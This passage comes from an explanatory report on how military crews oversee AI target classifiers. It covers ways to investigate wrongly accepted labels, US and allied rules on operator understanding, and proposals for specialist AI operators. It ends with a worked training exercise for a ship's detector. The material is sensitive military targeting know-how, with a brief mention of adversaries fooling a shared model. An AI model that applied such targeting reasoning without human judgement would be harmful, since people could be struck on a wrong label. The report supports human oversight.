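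| Every report and strike that used the label | To connect a wrong label with any harm |

A crew's overall acceptance rate does not show whether it can tell right labels from wrong ones. Suppose two crews each see 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong, and each accepts 900. The first crew accepts 810 right labels and 90 wrong ones, which is 90% of each kind. The second accepts 880 right labels and 20 wrong ones. Only the second crew is telling them apart, but a log of clicks would record 900 acceptances for each.

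Even the first crew may not have trusted the labels blindly, because the wrong labels may have looked just like the right ones. To check, investigators could show the same screens to other analysts without telling them the outcome. If these analysts reject 70 of the 100 wrong labels while accepting nearly all the right ones, the crew missed errors it could have seen. The time records would then help investigators determine whether the crew didn't look or had no time to look.

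Finding out what each object was would be the hardest part. A strike may destroy the evidence, and units have little reason to return to an object they decided to ignore. If investigators check only accepted labels, they will not learn how many correct ones the crew rejected. They would do better to draw a random sample of all labels, including rejected ones, and check each one against later images or reports from the ground. They would also need to search some images in which the detector marked nothing, to find objects that both it and the crew missed.

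*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm (2022)* sorted thousands of past incidents of civilian harm by what went wrong, such as a pilot connecting information about a threat with the wrong location and hitting civilians and friendly forces. Investigators could use the records above to extend this method, adding separate categories for a wrong label that an operator accepted, a correct label from which someone drew the wrong conclusion, and an old database entry that nobody checked.

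## What operators are required and taught to know

Official rules describe only in general terms what an operator should understand about a classifier. An investigator will want to know this after finding that an operator accepted a wrong label.

### What the rules demand

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI include traceability, under which the relevant staff should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. NATO and Britain's defence ministry have their own AI principles. Britain's include one on understanding, and a policy document, JSP 936, covers how to put them into practice. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover military use, but its Article 14 is more specific, naming automation bias as something the people overseeing a high-risk system should watch for.

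The main American rule on weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that are crewed or remotely operated. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must use such systems with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) quotes Pentagon policy as also calling for "appropriate levels of human judgement" and "transparent feedback on system status".

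The word "appropriate" doesn't specify how much care, judgement or understanding is enough, so someone else has to decide. It is also doubtful how far the directive applies to an operator who accepts labels on a platform like Maven, which displays information and passes on orders but isn't itself a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain from detection to strike should count as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition.

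On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect service members if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers a separate attempt in Congress to write rules on the subject.

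NSPM-11 also makes commanders at every level personally accountable, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. However, the obligations it lists under that heading concern censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, so a commander could meet all of them and still approve a strike on a lorry that a classifier had mislabelled.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is moving towards a different role for the operator. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine says that humans now initiate actions, but envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon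 official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### How far the Pentagon has carried out its own guidance

In 2021, the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI in a memo. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, reviewed them in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is "not a department instruction".

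GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon had 378 AI uses on record in February 2026, so ten projects can't show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Monitoring still matters to operators, because an unmonitored classifier can get worse without anyone warning them.

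The Pentagon also has few people to teach its guidance. Its Responsible AI Division, which helps manage education in responsible AI, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. A working council meant to share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the outlet that the staff shortage could make it harder to build AI literacy, and that service members need to recognise when not to delegate a decision to a machine.

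These findings concern the department's central office. The services and individual units run their own courses, so a particular crew may be much better prepared than the figures suggest.

### A test that an operator could fail

"Appropriate understanding" would be a more meaningful standard if there were a test of it that operators could fail. A written exam on neural networks would be a poor test, because an officer could explain convolutional filters perfectly and still accept the classifier's label when it called a buoy a fast attack craft. Knowing that the classifier had no class for buoys might lead an officer to reject that label, even if they had never heard of a filter.

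A better test could begin by having operators name the common objects in their area that are missing from their classifier's class list, and the weather and ranges in which engineers tested it. They could then be asked whether labels with a score of 0.92 that were right 92% of the time in clear weather would be right as often in fog, and should fail if they answer yes.

The operator would then see 100 images, 50 labeled correctly and 50 labeled incorrectly, and accept or reject each label. Passing might require accepting at least 45 of the correct labels and rejecting at least 35 of the wrong ones. Someone who accepted every label or rejected every label would fail. Someone who tossed a coin for each label would reject 35 or more of the wrong ones only about 3 times in 1,000. The wrong labels would have to be ones that a skilled analyst can catch. The test should also include some images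 that don't contain enough evidence to judge the label, for which the right answer is "I can't tell", and score them separately.

The appropriate pass mark for operators' understanding depends on what the unit does with a rejected label and which mistakes it can tolerate. If 50 of 1,000 labels in the field are wrong, an operator who barely passes would reject 35 of the wrong labels but also 95 correct ones. The share of accepted labels that are right would rise from 95% to 98.3%. If a rejected label leads to a second look, 95 extra looks may be acceptable before a strike. If the crew instead ignores every boat whose label it rejects, some of the 95 boats it wrongly ignores may be armed.

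### Users, translators and commanders

Eichler and Thompson argue in War on the Rocks that general knowledge of neural networks is enough for most soldiers. An infantryman, for example, needs to understand roughly how a network arrives at an answer but doesn't need to know how to build one. They complain that users of military software often get a technical guide and little teaching on how the program works, which they compare to putting a pilot in an unfamiliar cockpit with one line of instructions. A soldier with a rough understanding may notice something the software didn't take into account, such as the clothes that local fighters wear.

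This is a good argument for teaching everyone the basics, but knowing the basics isn't enough to tell which labels are wrong. An officer can know that networks use shortcuts without knowing that this detector responds to wakes. Participants in the baseball experiment saw the classifier's answer after every picture and still predicted its errors poorly, so watching a classifier work may not teach operators when it will be wrong either.

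Eichler and Thompson's second proposal, which goes further towards filling this gap, is to give units "application translators", officers or non-commissioned officers who know computer science and statistics. A pilot with a technical question can ask an experienced maintainer, but a soldier with a question about software usually has no one comparable to ask, because contractors build and maintain most of it. A translator could learn how a particular classifier fails, teach the crew about those failures, and report new ones to the developers.

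Major Jeffrey Wilson of the US Army's V Corps puts more of the burden on the system. He told Blanco that the aim is "not to make every Soldier an AI expert" but to build systems that match the way the unit fights. He wants less complexity for the user, which requires careful work beforehand on inputs, definitions and data. The number of users supports this view. Maven officially has over 50,000, so even an eight-hour course for everyone would take over 400,000 working hours, and some of the material would be out of date after the next update.

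A well-designed display could remind operators of some of a classifier's limits. If engineers tested a detector only up to 5 kilometres, the screen could mark the label on any object beyond that range as untested. There is some military evidence that such information helps. In an experiment by Heldin and colleagues, fighter pilots using an automated aid made more correct classifications if they could see how uncertain a sensor was. They also trusted the aid more, which was good only because their classifications improved too.

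But a display can warn only about conditions its designers anticipated. Wilson also expects simpler interaction to speed up decisions, and an operator who can accept a label effortlessly may have less reason to question it. Blanco's article describes an exercise but doesn't report how many wrong labels the soldiers caught, so it can't show which effect is larger.

*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, focuses on commanders, who need to understand AI systems well enough to work with them and challenge them. Balis and O'Neill argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer enough, and that more oversight of the technology won't prevent people from misusing it. In their view, commanders and operators need training and experience in judging a system's inputs, process and outputs, and the armed forces have to change how they organise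 headquarters, careers and decisions.

The vehicle near Barisha, which the detector had labelled correctly, shows why a commander's questions would differ from an analyst's. A commander could have asked how long anyone had watched the vehicle, where it had come from, and what evidence besides its position suggested that it was a threat. A commander can learn to ask these questions in an afternoon. It is harder to build a headquarters where a junior analyst can answer "we don't know" and the commander will wait, which supports Balis and O'Neill's emphasis on organisation.

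### A specialist who watches the network

Feldman and colleagues propose a new job, the "AI operator", who would look after the AI while the warfighter supervised the weapons and planned the mission. Two of them work for the defence contractor ASRC Federal and the third for the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. They compare AI weapons to war elephants, which were trained and powerful but liable to panic when they met something new. The AI operator's role is like that of the mahout, who guided the elephant while soldiers in a tower on its back did the fighting.

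The specialist would have several models with different designs or training data, ideally all running at once. Displays would show the models' layer activity and the parts of the input that influenced them. If one model began to behave oddly, the specialist could switch to another, fall back on a program with fixed rules, or turn the AI off. If jamming cut the link to a weapon, a second AI that had learned by shadowing the specialist would take over supervision. If the same anomaly appeared in a large share of the models, the weapon would have to stop fighting.

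Their best argument is that if every drone carries the same model, an enemy who finds one way to fool it can fool them all. The soldier using a drone usually can't change the model, but a specialist with a different one ready could. In the Modern War Institute essay, Thom Hawkins, an AI project officer for the US Army, gives another reason for the job, which is that the person paired with an AI system rarely has the expertise to audit its output.

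The proposal rests on analogy and has not been tested experimentally. A mahout could see an elephant panic, but no equally clear sign of trouble is known for a network. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a good model's behavior is complex, neither too simple nor chaotic, but this is too vague to act on. Their proposed displays include heat maps, which often fail to distinguish sound networks from faulty ones. If the second AI learns by copying the specialist, it may be no better prepared than the first for an attack the specialist never saw.

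Comparing the models' labels is more promising than watching their layers. If two models normally disagree on 5% of images, they should disagree on about 10 images in 200, and rarely on more than 20 by chance. If fog raises that number to 40, the specialist has strong evidence that something has changed, even without knowing any image's true label. An operator who sees only one model's labels, one at a time, would miss this.

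Disagreement doesn't show which model to switch to, though. The specialist would have to find out what some of the objects were. If model A was right on 14 of 20 checked images where exactly one model was right, the result would favor A, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The specialist could reasonably prefer A while collecting more checks, but wouldn't have grounds to tell the crew that A was reliable. The method also fails when both models make the same mistake, as networks trained on similar images often do.

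### When there is no time to understand

Hawkins argues that even experts may struggle to understand how some AI works, and that general users have no chance of doing so. As armed forces shorten the time between detection and action, commanders have less opportunity to understand the reasoning behind a recommendation but feel pressed to decide anyway.

In *The Devil You Know*, Clark and McLemore (2019) distinguish "restrained" AI, which runs slowly enough for people to understand what it is doing, from "unrestrained" AI, which may act too fast for them to do so. A naval commander might keep a ship's close defences restrained in normal times and lift the restraint in a crisis, accepting a higher risk of hitting friendly forces. Clark and McLemore, both US Navy officers, want trained operators rather than vendors to certify what each system may do, and commanders to answer for the results.

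They cite the Patriot batteries in Iraq as an example. After the third incident in under two weeks, the US Army required a human order before each launch, and Patriots did not shoot down another friendly aircraft. The order may have helped, but the main phase of the invasion ended within weeks, so there was little time for another mistake. According to the British inquiry, a crew had also made the decision to fire on the Tornado. Requiring a human order doesn't help much if the crew believes a wrong classification.

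Even a well-trained operator may have more labels than they can check. If a detector produces 200 labels an hour and a proper check takes one minute, one operator can check 60 of them. The other 140 wait if a person must approve every action, but if the system acts unless a person stops it, it acts on those labels without a check. Better training might shorten the check to 40 seconds, which would let the operator check 90 labels an hour and still leave 110 unchecked.

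This is a strong argument for restricting what an unchecked label can trigger. For instance, it could automatically point a camera but not a weapon. A commander could also limit a classifier to places and conditions in which engineers have tested it, or limit the number of labels to what the crew can check. However, Clark and McLemore warn that slowing AI down may be dangerous against an opponent who doesn't, and a crew facing an incoming missile may die while checking. That is a reason for narrow rules about missile defence, but it doesn't justify the same speed against a parked lorry.

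None of these proposals includes a test of whether crews that followed it would reject more wrong labels. Balis and O'Neill drew on published research and interviews, and the others on experience and argument. The proposals conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different people. A unit could teach everyone basic probability, teach a classifier's crew how that classifier fails, and still forbid the crew to fire on a label alone.

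### Practising on selected failures

Ordinary experience is a slow way to learn where a classifier fails. If 2% of labels are wrong, an operator has to see about 1,500 labels to encounter 30 errors. At ten seconds per label, that would take more than four hours, even with someone supplying the right answer every time. An instructor with a tested set of images can instead choose 30 errors and 30 correct labels, which a trainee can review in ten minutes.

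The correctly labelled images shown to trainees should resemble the ones the classifier got wrong. One player in Bansal's assembly-line game was slow to discover that colour was irrelevant. An instructor could make this clear sooner by showing a green lorry in woodland that the classifier got wrong, a green lorry in the open that it got right, and a brown lorry in woodland that it got wrong. The trainee can then see that woodland predicts the errors better than colour does. After each group of images, trainees could write down a rule for when to check the classifier's label, then test the rule on the next group.

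A trainee who has just seen a classifier fail on half of a set of examples selected to show its failures may reject far too many labels on watch. Instructors should therefore state the real error rate and finish with a set of images on which the classifier fails at that rate.

A rule about when to check can be more useful than a general instruction to be careful. In the table's example, 40 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and 24 of those errors are among 100 small boats moving at speed. A check is assumed to take one minute, catch three-quarters of wrong labels, and lead the operator to reject 5% of correct ones.

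| | Check every label | Check only small boats at speed |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Wrong labels caught | 30 | 18 |
| Correct labels rejected | 48 | About 4 |

An operator who checks every label removes 30 errors but adds 48, so the labels become less accurate overall. The rule removes fewer errors but makes the labels more accurate, provided the failures are concentrated in a group that the operator can recognise. If the 40 errors were spread evenly, the 100 labels checked under the rule would contain only 4 of them, and the operator would catch 3 while rejecting about 5 correct labels.

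### Judging before seeing the label

An operator's agreement with a classifier is better evidence that the classifier is right if the operator judged the image before seeing its label. If a classifier is right on 90% of images, an operator is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, they would both be right in 72 of 100 cases and both wrong in 2. With only two possible labels, they would agree in those 74 cases, and the shared label would be right in 97% of them.

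If the operator instead saw the label first and copied it in half the cases, the two would agree 87 times in 100, which looks better, but the shared label would be right only 93% of the time. The operator would also correctly contradict the classifier 4 times instead of 8. People later in the process would see more agreement and have less reason to rely on it.

When the operator's independent judgement differs from the classifier's label, the disagreement is better used as a signal to get more evidence than as a reason to side with the operator. In the first version of the example, they disagree 26 times and the classifier is right in 18, so a crew that always followed the operator would do worse than one that always followed the classifier. If getting more evidence takes five minutes a case, the 26 disagreements in 100 labels would add 130 minutes, so a unit would have to reserve the procedure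 for labels that could lead to a strike or an alarm.

The display could show the box around an object but hide the class name until the operator has chosen a class or "can't tell". This would keep some of the speed that the detector was meant to provide, because the detector would still do the searching. The operator's judgement wouldn't be wholly independent, since the box reveals that the system found something, but the operator would make it before seeing the words "fast attack craft".

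Designers could also disable the accept button for a few seconds. A ten-second pause on each of 500 labels would take 83 minutes of a shift. The pause might interrupt a run of automatic clicking, but it gives the operator no new information. Ingram's participants already rejected nearly all the wrong labels on clear pictures, so a pause could have prevented few errors there. They accepted many more wrong labels on blurred pictures, where looking longer might not have revealed much. A pause seems most useful when the picture is clear, the operator is hurried, and the decision can wait.

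### A training exercise for a ship's detector

The bridge officer introduced earlier could practise these skills in about an hour. The exercise begins with a one-page description of the detector. Its details are invented here, but developers should be able to supply real ones.

| | What the crew learns |
|---|---|
| Class list | Fast attack craft, fishing boat and patrol vessel, with no class for buoys, debris or uncrewed craft |
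| Training conditions | Daylight photographs from ships' cameras, at 1 to 5 km, in calm or moderate seas |
| Known failures | It called 18 of 60 fishing boats at speed "fast attack craft", and 12 of 40 drifting attack craft "fishing boat" |
| Not tested | Night, fog and ranges above 5 km |

The crew then works through 20 cases in mixed order. Twelve are correct labels in ordinary conditions. Three are known failures, and three are correct labels that look like them, such as a real attack craft with a broad wake. The last two are objects that fit no class on the list. The crew can ask for another sensor eight times, which is enough for every doubtful case. A trainee who asks every time will run out of requests after the eighth case, while one who never asks will accept five wrong labels.

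In one case, a boat 3 kilometres away is moving fast with a broad wake, and the screen shows "fast attack craft" with a score of 0.88. The trainee should recognise the pattern from the list of known failures. Measuring the boat's speed by radar may not resolve the question, because the wake already shows that it is moving fast. The trainee could find new evidence through binoculars, such as nets or a gun mount.

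In a later case, an uncrewed survey craft with a low hull, flat panels and a thin mast appears 7 kilometres away. The trainee has never seen one before, and the screen shows "fast attack craft" with a score of 0.93. The trainee shouldn't rely on the high score, because the object is beyond the tested range and doesn't look like anything on the class list. The trainee should tell the captain "unidentified small craft, detector label not confirmed", since reporting a fast attack craft would present the detector's output as the crew's own identification.

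Next, the trainee must decide whether there is time to find out more. If the object were an attack craft closing at 40 knots (about 20.6 metres a second) with weapons effective at 3 kilometres, it would need 194 seconds to get within range. In this exercise, an infrared camera takes 30 seconds to turn and focus, and a steady radar track takes 60, so there is time for both. If the object had first appeared at 4 kilometres, the trainee would have only 49 seconds. The right decision then would be to warn the captain at once and use the camera while the ship prepares to defend itself.

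The trainee should also ask what each possible answer would change. Say that the trainee puts the chance of an attack craft at 20% before using the radar, and that the instructor supplies these figures:

| Radar measurement | How often attack craft give it | How often other small objects give it | Chance of an attack craft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 knots | 10% | 80% | 3% |
| Above 30 knots | 60% | 3% | 83% |

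The two results lead to very different actions, so the measurement is worth a minute. The radar shows 4 knots, which doesn't rule out a drifting attack craft, so the officer keeps watching the object but has no reason to treat it as an attack. A second detector trained on the same photographs would have been less useful, since it would have no class for a survey craft either.

The instructor should score the trainees' reasons and timing as well as their final decisions, because a trainee who called the survey craft harmless because it "looked slow" was right by luck. Asking for radar, reporting the object as unidentified and continuing to watch it would have been a good response even if the craft had turned out to be armed. A unit could check whether the exercise works by giving it to half its crews and an ordinary lecture of the same length to the rest, then testing everyone on new images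 a few weeks later. The test should record how many wrong labels the crews catch, how many correct labels they reject and how long they take.

The pictures of the survey craft should then go to the developers, who can add them to the training images and add survey craft to the class list. Feldman and colleagues describe a similar remedy. After the defenders of Megara used burning pigs to scare off Antigonus Gonatas's elephants in 266 BC, he housed pigs with his elephants to get them used to the animals. Until the crew receives and tests the retrained version, the one-page description should list survey craft among the objects that the detector can't name.
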